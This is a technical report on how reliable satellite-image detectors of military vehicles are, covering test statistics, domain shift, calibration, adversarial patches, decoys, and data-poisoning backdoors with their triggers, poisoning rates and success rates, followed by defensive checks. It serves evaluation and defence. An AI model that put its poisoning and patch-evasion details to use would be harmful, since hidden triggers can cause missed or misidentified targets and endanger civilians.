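Small test sets can make a detector look more reliable than it is. A detector that finds all 300 launchers in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 1%, because a detector with that miss rate would find 300 in a row about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). Under the rule of three, a system with no failures in n trials could still have a failure rate as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level.

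Under this rule, testing each condition separately takes many launchers. Dividing 300 launchers among six conditions leaves 50 for each, and even detecting all 50 is consistent with a miss rate of up to 6%. If the detector finds 45 of the 50, its measured recall is 90%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. Empty tiles are much easier to get, and 3,000 of them without a false alarm are enough to support the claim that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 0.1%.

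All of this assumes that the trials are independent, so thirty pictures of one launcher taken on one afternoon count as little more than a single trial.

### New regions, sensors and weather

Fang and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University, the US Army Research Laboratory and Florida State University, trained four car detector designs on New Zealand images and tested them on Utah images of the same resolution. AP50 was between 53% and 63%. The same designs scored between 50% and 71% after training on DOTA, a public dataset. At least part of the shortfall came from the change of place, even though cars look much the same in New Zealand and Utah. The team then generated artificial Utah scenes, using real Utah images labelled only by whether they contained a car, and the designs first trained on New Zealand images rose to between 69% and 75%.

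Open-vocabulary detectors, which search for whatever a user describes in words, did much worse in Utah, at 9% to 18%. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) also found that such models worked on uncluttered overhead images but failed on crowded ones with objects of very different sizes.

Reliance on the background can explain some of these losses. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the vehicles in MSTAR, a widely used set of radar images of ten military vehicles. A model trained on what remained still named the right vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On a newer set with 40 types of civilian vehicle, a model's accuracy was 96.8% in the scenes its training images came from and 22.8% in new scenes. When Shaya hid the background in both training and testing, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8%,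 so the background had been causing some of the errors. These models name a vehicle that someone has already located and cut out of the image, so the results concern identification more than search. A buyer with access to the training process can repeat the check by hiding the objects and retraining the model. A score that stays high suggests that the model relies on the background.

Accuracy also fell as the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle grew. With the number of training images held constant, it averaged 57% when the gap was 15 degrees, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Training on more angles did not help unless one of them was closer to the test angle.

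A change of sensor can affect two tasks in opposite ways. *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025) reports that a model moved to images from a new satellite, Kanyini, became much worse at detecting clouds and slightly better at mapping floods. A detector that does well on one task after a change of supplier may therefore still do badly on another task.

Detectors can tolerate some loss of image quality. For *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026), researchers degraded Maxar images of ships and found that going from 1-metre to 2-metre pixels generally lowered AP50 by 4 to 8 points. Moderate blur or noise did little harm, while severe blur and noise together did the most. The researchers retrained the detectors for every setting, though only once each. A detector in service that received worse images without retraining would probably lose more accuracy.

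Some weather conditions reduce a detector's accuracy much more than others. In *AegisBench* (2026), three detectors that find people in drone images lost at most 11% of their recall in rain but all of it in low light. A requirement that a detector work "in bad weather" is therefore too broad to test.

Larger training sets can help a good deal. *LEVIRDet* (2026) presents a detector trained on 159 object classes. It scored between about 74 and 84 mAP on four public benchmarks that supplied none of its training images. This is good evidence that a detector can still perform well on images from a new source. But at least one of the paper's comparisons reports the best result over a range of thresholds, and a user in a new region would need labelled images from that region to find the best threshold.

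Few accuracy figures for military detectors are public, and those are old. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a 2024 Bloomberg report of tests in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The training data came largely from deserts, and the success rate fell elsewhere. The summary uses "Maven" for the whole system, so it is unclear which model was tested. A single success rate also leaves out false alarms.

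NGA has continued to work on its models since then, so the 60% figure may be out of date. Its director, Whitworth, said in 2025 that the time between an object's appearance and its detection had fallen by 80% (Defense One, *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats*). That figure is mostly a measure of speed. GZERO Media (2026), introducing an interview with the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, still listed failure outside the training environment among the technology's limits.

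### Telling a T-72 from a T-90

A detector can distinguish a tank from ground, trucks and buildings by its size and outline. Telling a T-72 from a T-90 is harder because their hulls are similar, a little under 7 metres long and under 4 metres wide, or about 14 by 7 pixels when each pixel covers 50 centimetres. The details that distinguish the two, such as the outline of the turret, the armour blocks and the sights, may fill only a pixel or two, and a shadow or a net can easily change those pixels. Crews also bolt extra armour onto both tanks. The people who label the images face the same difficulty, which limits how precisely a test can measure the detector's accuracy.

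Pierson writes that, for targeting, people must validate a model's outputs across sensors, conditions and time. A good score on a broad class does not replace this validation. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), for example, merged tanks, trucks, cars and buses into one "vehicle" class. This suited its purpose of trying out models trained on civilian data, but a buyer cannot use the scores to judge how well the models identify types of tank.

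Gaps in the training data make a detector more likely to confuse vehicle types. Shaya trained a model on images of most vehicle types at the test angle but left a few types out. Accuracy on the omitted types was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had images at that angle. The model assigned most of them to types it had seen from that angle. By the same logic, a detector trained on many overhead images of T-72s and few of T-90s will tend to report a T-90 as a T-72.

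The confidence score may not drop when an object is of a type missing from the training data. Awais and colleagues removed one ship type from the training data at a time and checked whether low confidence picked out the unfamiliar ships. For tankers in the Gaofen-3 images, it did worse than chance. A measure of how much each image differed from the training images worked well for those tankers, but did no better than chance for tankers in the Sentinel-1 images.

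A test report should give the share of tanks found and, separately, a table of true types against reported types. If a detector finds 95 of 100 T-90s but labels 40 of them T-72, its recall for "tank" is still 95%, because that figure doesn't count errors in type.

### Calibration and conformal prediction

To check how reliable a confidence score of 0.9 is, testers collect all detections with scores near 0.9 and count how many are correct. If only 60% are, the detector is overconfident, and software can show 0.6 instead of 0.9 for later detections, a correction called calibration.

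A detector's calibrated scores are reliable only where the mix of objects and empty ground is similar to that in the calibration region. Suppose that 90 of 100 launcher detections scored near 0.9 are correct in that region. In a region with a tenth as many launchers, an equally large search would produce 9 correct detections and still 10 false ones. Fewer than half would be correct, although the detector would still score them near 0.9.

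Conformal prediction replaces the model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the truth at a guaranteed rate. Suppose analysts have 99 images of tanks whose types they know, and they accept an error rate of 10%. They record the score that the model gave to the true type in each image and use the tenth lowest as a cut-off. For a new tank, the software lists every type that scores at or above the cut-off. A sharp image may produce only "T-72", while a blurred one may produce "T-72 or T-90". A poor model will produce longer lists, but over many tanks they will still include the true type at least 90% of the time.

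Conformal prediction can also limit the share of objects that a detector misses. Copley, Finlay and Hiett (2024) studied this at the British defence laboratory Dstl in *Application of Conformal Prediction to Aerial and Satellite Images*, with the Tyche satellite in mind. UK Space Command launched Tyche in August 2024. The satellite processes images in orbit and can send only limited data to the ground, so the choice of what to send matters.

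Instead of using Tyche's own images, the team trained one small detector on 3.5-metre images from another satellite, Vision-1, and another on drone pictures of floating objects. Such a detector first proposes thousands of boxes per image, each with a score. Conformal risk control then sets the score cut-off so that the expected share of missed objects stays below a chosen limit. The team tried limits from 10% to 30% for the drone pictures, but only from 30% to 50% for the satellite images. Both detectors gave some real objects scores close to zero, and a cut-off low enough to keep those would also let through a great many false boxes. The chosen limit applies only to missed objects, and Copley and colleagues warn that too many false detections will frustrate analysts.

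The guarantee assumes that the new images and the calibration images are exchangeable, as if all were drawn at random from the same pool. A new sensor, the first snow or a repainted launcher breaks this assumption, but the software will keep displaying the old error rate. Even when the assumption holds, the rate is an average, so an overall 10% can include 2% in the desert and 40% in snow. Someone has to keep checking fresh samples by hand and recalibrate when the results drift.

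### Decoys, camouflage and printed patches

An adversary who knows that software searches the images has good reason to change how its equipment looks. One method researchers have tried outdoors is a printed pattern, or patch, designed to lower a detector's score. For *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) put such patches on the roofs of three cars or on the ground around them and filmed the cars from about 40 and 60 metres up.

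In computer simulations, the patches on the ground worked best, reducing the detector's score for the presence of an object to as little as 14% of normal. They were weaker outdoors, where the score stayed at 43% and 75% of normal in two trials. Roof patches left between 20% and 34% of the normal score in a side street, but up to 75% in a car park. Whether this hides the car depends on the detection threshold. With a normal score of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.3, a car that kept a quarter of its score (0.23) would be filtered out, but one that kept three quarters (0.68) would still be detected.

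These results are close to a best case for the attacker. Woo and Lee had full knowledge of the detector, an older design called YOLOv3. Random patterns also cut the score by 16% to 29% in the standard simulation, so covering part of the scene lowers the score even without a specially designed pattern. The attack would be harder against satellite images. The roof patches were about 1.2 metres long, or two to three pixels in a 50-centimetre image, which is too few to show a detailed pattern. A patch large enough for a satellite would have to cover something like a hangar roof or an aircraft's wings, where an analyst who looked at the image might well notice it.

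Nets and paint are simpler and can work even if the adversary knows nothing about the detector. Testers can measure their effect by photographing the force's own vehicles with and without them and reporting recall for each case. They should repeat the test when the adversary adopts a new pattern.

Decoys add false detections even when the detector works as its developers intended, because an inflatable launcher has the right shape. Suppose the adversary places 200 good decoys on empty tiles in the region of the earlier search, and the detector marks 180 of them. Precision falls only from 15% to 13%, but analysts can dismiss most of the 1,000 ordinary false alarms at a glance, and they cannot do that with good decoys. If they remove all the ordinary false alarms, 360 detections remain, and half of them are decoys. A test set should therefore include decoys, and the results should report separately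 how often the detector marks them. Analysts need a second, independent source to catch the decoys that get through. Whitworth told Defense One that his agency always looks for corroboration before it confirms an identification.

Ordinary trials cannot put an upper limit on the risk of deception. The rule of three assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones, but an adversary will look for a case where the detector fails and then repeat it. Testers can imitate this search by giving a separate team vehicles, nets and paint, and recording how many attempts it needs to fool the detector. Even that team is unlikely to find a backdoor, because it does not know the trigger.

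## How poisoned training data changes a detector

An adversary who can alter some of a detector's training examples can deliberately add a weakness, and can choose one that testers are unlikely to find. Nets, paint and decoys exploit accidental weaknesses that the detector already has.

### Why altered examples change the model

A model in training has no way to check a label against the ground. It adjusts its numbers to reduce the loss, whether the labels are right or wrong. Suppose that a training set contains 1,000 launchers and that an attacker deletes the boxes around 200 of them. The model has to settle on a confidence *p* for objects that look like launchers. A common loss adds −log *p* for each launcher with a box and −log(1 − *p*) for each one without. If the model cannot tell the 200 from the other 800, its average loss per launcher is

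−0.8 log *p* − 0.2 log(1 − *p*),

which is lowest at *p* = 0.8. More generally, if a share *q* of similar-looking examples have the altered label, the best confidence is 1 − *q*. All launchers now get lower scores, including those the attacker never touched. This is general degradation, and an ordinary accuracy test can reveal it.

Now suppose the 200 launchers without boxes all have a blue tarpaulin on the roof, and no other launcher has one. The model can now distinguish the two groups, so it can reduce its loss to almost zero by assigning a confidence near 1 to launchers without a tarpaulin and near 0 to launchers with one. This is a backdoor, and the tarpaulin is its trigger. Recall on an ordinary test set does not change, because none of the launchers in it has a blue tarpaulin.

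Real detectors often fall between these two cases. If the model only partly learns to rely on the tarpaulin, its detection of bare launchers also suffers somewhat. The backdoor also weakens if some examples contradict it. With another 100 launchers that have a tarpaulin and keep their boxes, *q* is 200/300 and the best confidence is about 0.33, so a detector with a threshold of 0.3 would still show launchers under a tarpaulin. The danger therefore depends more on how consistently the wrong label goes with the trigger than on the share of the whole dataset that an attacker alters.

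An attacker can poison training data without using wrong labels. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "dirty-label" poisoning, which changes the labels, from "clean-label" poisoning, which keeps plausible labels and alters the pixels. A person who checks clean-label examples one by one will find every label correct.

### Wrong classes, missing objects and invented objects

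A backdoor can make a detector misclassify an object, draw no box around it, or draw a box where there is nothing. BadDet, a 2022 set of attacks that much later work builds on, covered all three. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that a more recent attack, Detector Collapse, produces all three across a whole scene with a single backdoor.

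The effects differ in how likely an analyst is to notice them. If the detector marks a launcher that isn't there, someone will probably look at the box and find the spot empty. If it labels a bus as a launcher, an analyst who expects launchers in that area may accept the label, which puts the people in the bus at risk. If it misses a real launcher, it draws no box, so nobody has a reason to look there.

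Some backdoors affect only the object that carries the trigger, while others affect every object in the image. Software cuts satellite images into tiles, so a trigger of the second kind on a shed roof could change the labels of all the vehicles in the same tile, but probably not those in the next tile.

### What each attacker needs

An attacker needs access during training, to plant the behaviour, and again later, to put the trigger in an image that the detector processes.

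**Public datasets.** Anyone who publishes a dataset can alter its images and labels but cannot control what else a developer trains on. If 3,000 of 10,000 public images are poisoned and the developer adds 90,000 clean ones, the poisoned share falls from 30% to 3%. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) reports that military developers increasingly use open datasets and pretrained models because starting from scratch takes too long or is impossible.

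**A labelling contractor's staff** can move, delete or rename boxes, but they normally cannot change the pixels or the training program. The size of NGA's planned labelling purchase suggests how much work passes through such firms. A dishonest worker who handles 1% of the images could alter only about 1% of the examples that contain a given trigger, and the correct labels on the rest would contradict the altered ones. The contractor's management, or someone who can change the files after the staff have finished, could alter nearly all of those examples.

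Developers often download a model that someone else trained and then train it further on their own images. The supplier controlled everything about the original training. Abbasi and colleagues describe backdoors that pass from a pretrained model into the models that others build on it, so using clean images for the further training does not fully protect the developer.

An attacker with access to the training system can change the data, the loss function or the finished model. Checking the training images may not reveal changes to the finished model. The attacker could be an employee of the model developer or an intruder who exploits a flaw in the cloud service.

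Putting a physical trigger in front of the detector can be easier than planting the backdoor, because an adversary can paint or cover its own vehicles without access to anyone else's computers. A digital trigger requires someone to edit the image file after the satellite takes the picture. Liezenga and colleagues consider this improbable for military systems, which have strict security. That reasoning is weaker for commercial imagery, which passes through several companies' systems before it reaches a detector.

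### The TNO experiment on military vehicles

Liezenga and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested how well poisoning works against detectors of military vehicles. They gathered 1,456 images from public online sources and labelled 2,438 vehicles in them as civilian cars, military trucks or military tanks. They then fine-tuned two pretrained detectors, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10, on this set.

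The team used a BadDet attack meant to change the class of every object in an image. In a chosen share of the training images, they blended a small, colourful patch into the top left corner and changed the labels to "military truck". They tried nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels across. They then tested each detector on clean images and on images with the patch.

They measured accuracy on the clean images with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is high only when both are high. The table gives the most successful patch size for each setting:

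| Detector | Training images poisoned | Highest attack success rate | F1 on clean images in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | – | 94.2% |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 28.9% | 80.1% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 52.2% | 71.5% |
| YOLOv10 | None | – | 94.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 39.4% | 79.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 49.5% | 69.1% |

The attack worked about half the time at its highest success rate, but the detector had then become so much worse on clean images that a buyer who tested it would probably have rejected it. The table also makes the attack look more effective than it usually was, because it shows only the best result from nine patch sizes. With 30% poisoning, YOLOv10's 39.4% success rate came from the smallest patch, and the other eight sizes reached only 17% to 24%. The original BadDet experiments had higher success rates with 30% poisoning, at 48.5% and 75.7%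 on two large sets of everyday photographs.

Liezenga and colleagues doubt that the patch caused most of the errors. The poisoned detectors also labelled many vehicles as military trucks in images without a patch, often at a similar or higher rate. Suppose a detector mislabels 25% of other vehicles as military trucks when the patch is present and 25% when it is absent. Its attack success rate is 25%, but the patch has had no effect. The wrong training labels seem to have made the models over-report military trucks with or without the patch, which is degradation rather than a backdoor. Reports of an attack success rate should therefore include the rate of the same error without the trigger.

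Larger patches did not reliably work better, and a size that suited one detector did not suit the other. An attacker would so need many trial runs to find a good setting, and would presumably have no access to the victim's training process to run them. Anyone who checked a sample of the labels would also have a good chance of noticing that a fifth or more were wrong.

The team concludes that military detectors are vulnerable to such attacks, but that the attacks are still underdeveloped. It is more worried that researchers will adapt clean-label methods from image classification, which need less poisoned data and are harder to spot by eye.

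### The patch screen

TNO also built AutoDetect, a program that screens a dataset for patches before training. It uses a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The team trained this network on ordinary photographs, so it reconstructs ordinary scenes fairly well and unusual patterns badly. AutoDetect measures the reconstruction error in each small square of an image and flags the image if the largest error is far outside the range for clean images.

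The team measured the screen by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patched image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. AutoDetect reached 0.941 on the military images and 0.965 and 0.970 on two sets of everyday photographs. The best competing method tested on the military images reached 0.902 there and did much worse on the everyday sets. AutoDetect doesn't need access to the detector, only a small set of hand-checked images, and 99 were enough for the military set.

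These scores are for patches 25 pixels across, the size of the squares the program examines. On everyday photographs, the AUROC fell to 0.527 for 15-pixel patches and 0.503 for 10-pixel patches, which is hardly better than guessing. Liezenga and colleagues question whether such small patches can poison a model well enough to matter, but with 30% poisoning, their own highest success rates came from a 15-pixel patch on YOLOv3 and a 10-pixel patch on YOLOv10.

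Half the images in the screening test contained a patch. If only one image in a thousand did, most flagged images would be false alarms, for the same reason that most detections are wrong in a search for rare launchers. The team did not test whether removing the flagged images and retraining would produce a clean detector.

### From web photographs to satellite images

Most of TNO's images show vehicles from the ground, and the vehicles appear far larger than a tank does in a satellite image with 50-centimetre pixels. At that resolution, TNO's smallest patch would be 5 metres across and its largest 25 metres. An adversary could lay out sheets that size or paint a roof, but could not fit most of these patches on a vehicle.

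The patches were also digital in both training and testing. A physical patch would fade, collect dust and cast shadows, and its image would pass through the atmosphere and the imagery firm's processing before reaching the detector. Liezenga and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether physical patches would behave the same way, for either the attack or the screen.

The 28.9% and 52.2% are therefore poor estimates for a satellite detector. A patch on a vehicle would probably be less effective because of the small number of pixels. But the images, labels and pretrained models for a satellite detector can come from the same kinds of supplier, and an attacker may find triggers that suit an overhead view better than a patch. The study is more useful as a warning that poisoning can fail and that a high success rate can have causes other than the trigger.

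### Stronger attacks in 2025 and 2026

Attackers who control the training process do much better. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) first found that researchers had overstated the success of earlier attacks. On everyday photographs from COCO, a public dataset, the original BadDet made detectors report the attacker's chosen class for about 99% of the objects with a trigger. But the detectors still reported the correct class for 45% to 76% of those objects, so many had two boxes with different labels. An analyst who saw both boxes would have reason to be suspicious, but the software might show only the one with the higher score.

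BadDet+ poisons half the training images and changes the loss function, so the attacker needs access to the training program. On COCO, objects with a small coloured square disappeared from the output 97% to 98% of the time. Accuracy on clean images fell by only about one point of mAP for two of the three detectors, but by six for the third.

Dunnett and colleagues then tested traffic sign detectors on photographs of real signs with a physical trigger attached. The trigger made the detectors miss the signs 60% to 85% of the time, depending on the detector and on where the trigger had been placed during training. On the same photographs, an earlier attack that altered only the training data succeeded from under 1% to 38% of the time, and the team's modified version of it reached 72% at most. The team concludes that altering the data alone is an unreliable way to plant a strong backdoor in a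 detector, even when a very large share of the images is poisoned.

The scale of satellite images would limit this attack too. The trigger measured a tenth of the object's shorter side, and the researchers left out any trigger smaller than 4 pixels. An object therefore had to be at least 40 pixels wide, which is 20 metres in an image with 50-centimetre pixels. A large aircraft or a ship could be that wide, but a tank is too small.

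In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied attacks by a dishonest supplier of pretrained models who controls all of training. Their trigger was an ordinary mug, photographed from many angles and inserted into the images by software. They poisoned 30% of the images to cause wrong classes and 70% to make objects disappear. The attack succeeded 91% of the time, averaged over six attack goals and many trigger positions in the image. An older method that always placed its trigger in one corner during training succeeded 94% of the time when the trigger was in that corner, but only 21% of the time across the whole image.

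DETOUR was especially effective at making the detector report objects that weren't there, with success rates of 97% or more wherever the mug appeared. But its trigger was usually 50 pixels wide in a 640-pixel image, and Liu and colleagues explain that a detector's internal processing tends to lose very small triggers. The reported tests digitally inserted pictures of a real mug, so they do not show how the backdoor would perform with a live camera.

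*CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports the result that should most concern a buyer of labelling services. The attacker changes only labels, in 1.5% of the images, and has no control over training. The trigger is an arrangement of ordinary objects, a person holding an umbrella overhead. The team trained YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 on the altered COCO labels and tested them on nine real videos. On average, the detectors mistook the person for a stop sign or missed the person entirely in more than 95% of the relevant frames. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one point of mAP50. The attack remained effective when more than about 0.9% of the images were poisoned.

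This seems to contradict Dunnett and colleagues' finding that poisoned data alone are unreliable. A likely explanation is that Zhao and colleagues poisoned their data more consistently. They searched all 118,287 training images for their arrangement and changed the labels in the 1,779 where they found it. That is a small share of the dataset, but it left few examples, if any, of a person under an umbrella with the correct label. The trigger was also large and made of objects that the detector already recognised. A program that screens images for patches would not detect this attack, because the pixels are unchanged.

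The evidence is narrow for 17,100 frames of video. Successive frames are nearly identical, and the last three videos, which varied the arrangement, show only two people and two umbrellas in a few combinations. The backdoor also sometimes activated by mistake. In the worst video, it did so in up to 11% of the frames that did not match the chosen arrangement, typically when the objects very nearly matched it. A tester might notice errors like these without knowing the trigger.

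The equivalent in satellite imagery might be two kinds of vehicle parked in a certain way, which would look unremarkable to an analyst. Nobody appears to have tested this. Zhao and colleagues saw the backdoor's effect in one of YOLOv3's output grids but not in a finer one, probably because each cell in the finer grid covers too little of the scene to include both objects. Detectors generally rely on finer grids for small objects, and most vehicles in satellite images are small.

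### Backdoors in models for satellite images

Most data-poisoning experiments on overhead images have so far tested models that classify a whole scene, for example as "harbour" or "forest", or that assign a class to each pixel. There seems to be no published test of a backdoor in an object detector for satellite images.

Brewer and colleagues introduced such attacks to satellite image analysis in 2022. According to the review *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022), they attacked land-use and road-quality classifiers and showed that the threat was serious. Their trigger was an easily visible white square of 25 by 25 pixels. At the 30-centimetre resolution of the land-use images, it would be 7.5 metres across on the ground, about the size of a large tarpaulin.

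*Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi, 2022) repeated the white-square attack with 30% of the training images poisoned. On a land-use set of 2,100 aerial images, the attack succeeded 45% to 86% of the time, depending on the model, and accuracy on clean images fell by 4 to 14 points. On a larger set of 10,000 images from Google Earth, it succeeded at least 94% of the time and accuracy barely fell. The same trigger can therefore be obvious in test results on one dataset and very hard to notice on another.

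Their own attack spreads a pattern over the whole image that a person can hardly see. The more effective of two patterns succeeded 88% to 92% of the time on the smaller set and 97% to 98% on the larger one, while accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3.4 percentage points. On pictures of Zurich from the QuickBird satellite, models that classify each pixel got 83% to 90% of the pixels wrong when the pattern was present. These figures count every error on images with the pattern, including some that the models would have made anyway, but models trained on clean data made far fewer errors.

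This trigger changes every part of the image, so an adversary on the ground could not produce it. Someone would have to add it to the file between the satellite and the detector, which makes it mainly a concern for whoever secures the delivery and storage of images. Satellite images can also contain bands that people do not normally display, such as near-infrared, so an analyst who inspects only the colour picture has not checked everything the model receives.

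### Comparing the assumptions

The success rates in these studies count different things, so the table is a guide to what each attacker needed and not a ranking:

| Study | Training images altered | What the attacker controls | Trigger when tested | Attack success | Loss of accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liezenga and colleagues | 20–40% | Images and labels | Digital patch | 5–52% | 3–32 points (F1) |
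| Dunnett and colleagues, disappearance | 50% | Data and training program | Digital square on COCO; physical square on traffic signs | 97–98% digital; 60–85% physical | 1–6 points (mAP, on COCO) |
| Liu and colleagues | 30% or 70% | The whole of training | Photographed mug, inserted digitally | 79–100%, averaged over positions | 0–8 points (mAP50) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1.5% | Labels only | Real people and umbrellas on video | 95–100% on average | Less than 1 point (mAP50) |
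| Dräger and colleagues, scene classification | 30% | Images and labels | Faint digital pattern over the whole image | 88–98% | 0–3 points (accuracy) |

A supplier that trains the model itself can poison a large share of the images, even half, because nobody else sees the training data and the buyer receives only the finished model. An attacker who publishes a dataset or works for a labelling firm has more reason to keep the share low, since other people may inspect the data. Inspection would probably expose the TNO attack. It might miss the label-only attack, because a random check of 100 images would include an altered one only about 78% of the time (1 − 0.985^100), and the person checking would still have to recognise that a missing or wrong label was more than a mistake.

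Only the traffic-sign photographs and the umbrella videos show physical triggers, and both were taken by cameras near the ground. Putting the trigger on a physical sign instead of adding it digitally reduced BadDet+'s success rate for most of the detectors, in some cases by about a third. The success rate would probably fall further in images taken from orbit, but no experiment described here measured by how much.

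### Whether it has happened

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a poisoned military detector. The TNO team would have had good reason to cite one, but it bases its warning on laboratory work and on the growing use of open data and pretrained models.

The lack of cases is weak evidence that poisoning is rare. Armed forces have reasons to keep such a discovery secret, and a backdoor causes no errors if its trigger never appears. Even an active backdoor can look like ordinary failure. If a detector normally finds 90 of 100 launchers and an adversary uses a trigger to hide three more, recall falls to 87%, which is well within the variation expected by chance in a sample of that size.

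By a rough calculation, the lack of public reports should barely change a planner's estimate of the chance that some military detector has been poisoned. Suppose the planner starts at 10% and sees a 5% chance that the public would have heard of such a case. After hearing nothing, the planner should lower the estimate only to about 9.5% (0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90)). Both starting numbers are guesses, but the estimate would drop sharply only if armed forces usually found poisoned detectors and usually disclosed them.

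An investigator who finds, after a mistaken strike, that a detector labeled a bus "launcher" has no record of earlier poisoning incidents that would make poisoning the likely cause. Snow, an unfamiliar vehicle type or a new sensor can cause the same error, and these failures are well documented.

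## Checking training data and models for poisoning

A detector with a well-made backdoor is just as likely to score well on clean images as one without, so a good score is not evidence that a detector has no backdoor. If a buyer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has such a backdoor, the estimate should still be 5% after the test, unless a trigger got into the test images by accident. If one tile in 100,000 contains something that sets off the backdoor, a test on 3,000 tiles has about a 3% chance of including such a tile, and the tester would then see a single unexplained error.

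Tests on clean images catch clumsy poisoning, such as TNO's. But *Sub-Band Backdoor Attack in Remote Sensing Imagery* (Islam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical victim as an organisation that pays an outside company to train its model and rejects the model only if it does badly on the organisation's own validation images. Such a buyer would accept a model whose backdoor doesn't reduce its performance on those images. The further checks a buyer can run depend on whether it can get the training data, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or only a paid interface that returns detections.

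### Recording where images and labels came from

A buyer with the training data can start by establishing who supplied each image and label. The main official guidance is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency issued with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. It recommends a record that people can add to but not delete from, with each change signed by the person who made it. Each file also gets a hash, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if the file does. If the database fails its integrity check before a training run, the developer should abort the run and audit the data.

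A useful entry for a satellite detector would list the satellite, the time of the image, the companies that processed it, the labelling firm, the individual labeller and any later corrections. If a labeller turns out to be dishonest, the developer can then find the affected images and every model trained on them.

Hashes matter most for public datasets that list web addresses instead of storing images. Anyone who buys an expired address can replace the picture there. The NSA and its partners estimate that gaining enough control to poison one large dataset could cost as little as $60.

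A hash cannot reveal changes made before it was recorded. To look for earlier changes, a buyer could order some of the same pictures directly from the imagery firm's archive and compare them with the training copies. This would expose a patch or faint pattern added after the pictures left the archive, if the firm processed both copies the same way. None of these checks would catch a labeller who enters false labels from the start, because those entries will carry valid signatures.

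### Relabelling a sample

The buyer can check the labels by having a second firm draw boxes on a sample of the images without seeing the first firm's work. Honest labellers also disagree, for instance about a blurred truck, but usually in varied ways. Poisoned labels are more likely to repeat the same kind of error, such as leaving launchers unboxed, and to share another feature, such as the worker who drew them or a particular object nearby.

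The sample has to be larger if altered labels are rarer. If 0.1% of the images have altered labels, a random sample must contain about 3,000 images to have a 95% chance of including one of them. Sampling by class can reduce the number of checks needed. If an attacker has relabelled 100 buses as launchers in a set with 2,000 launcher labels, 5% of those labels are false, and checking 60 launcher labels gives the same 95% chance of finding a false one. But if the attacker has deleted the boxes around 100 launchers, the altered images may be among tens of thousands that are recorded as empty.

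An attacker can avoid this check altogether with clean-label poisoning.

### What it costs to screen 100,000 images

Software can screen the whole set for anomalies, as NSA also recommends, but people then have to deal with the flags. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 images are poisoned, and that the screen catches 90% of the poisoned images and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones:

- poisoned images flagged = 100 × 90% = 90
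- clean images flagged = 99,900 × 5% = 4,995
- share of flags that are real = 90 / 5,085 ≈ 1.8%

At two minutes per image, checking the flagged images takes about 170 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts, compared with 3,300 hours for every image. But reviewers will see about 56 clean images for each poisoned one and may start to approve images without looking carefully. A supervisor can check for this by mixing in images with known alterations. If reviewers recognise 80% of the poisoned images they see, they remove 72, and 28 stay in the training set.

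A stricter threshold reduces the work but misses more poisoned images. If it catches 60% of the poisoned images and flags 0.5% of the clean ones, reviewers get about 560 images, which take them less than 19 hours, but 40 poisoned images are never flagged. The better choice depends partly on whether the poisoned images share a visible pattern, because a few examples may then be enough to search the rest of the set for it. If they do, it makes sense to review the images with the highest suspicion scores first and to lower the threshold only if the first batches contain poisoned images.

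Deleting all the flagged images without review could make the detector worse in the conditions where it is already weakest. It removes only 5% of the clean data, but an anomaly screen tends to flag unusual images, so that 5% may include most of the snow scenes or the only pictures of a new launcher.

A 90% catch rate also applies only to the kind of poisoning the screen was built for. TNO's patch screen is little use against small patches or label-only attacks. Abbasi and colleagues describe Anti-Backdoor Learning, a method for detecting poisoning during training. It treats examples with unusually low loss early in training as probably poisoned, since a trigger is often easier to learn than a real object, and later trains the model to unlearn them. An attacker could respond by making the trigger harder to learn.

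### Searching a finished model for triggers

A buyer who receives only the finished model can examine its weights or search for a trigger that activates a backdoor. The largest public test of these methods is TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. The US standards institute NIST and other test teams built collections of clean and backdoored models, and research teams wrote programs to tell them apart. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

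Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's weights without running the model on any images. It is fast and worked best on small models, when the teams had reference models to learn from. On large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect. A buyer of a satellite detector would probably first have to train dozens of clean and backdoored reference models of the same design.

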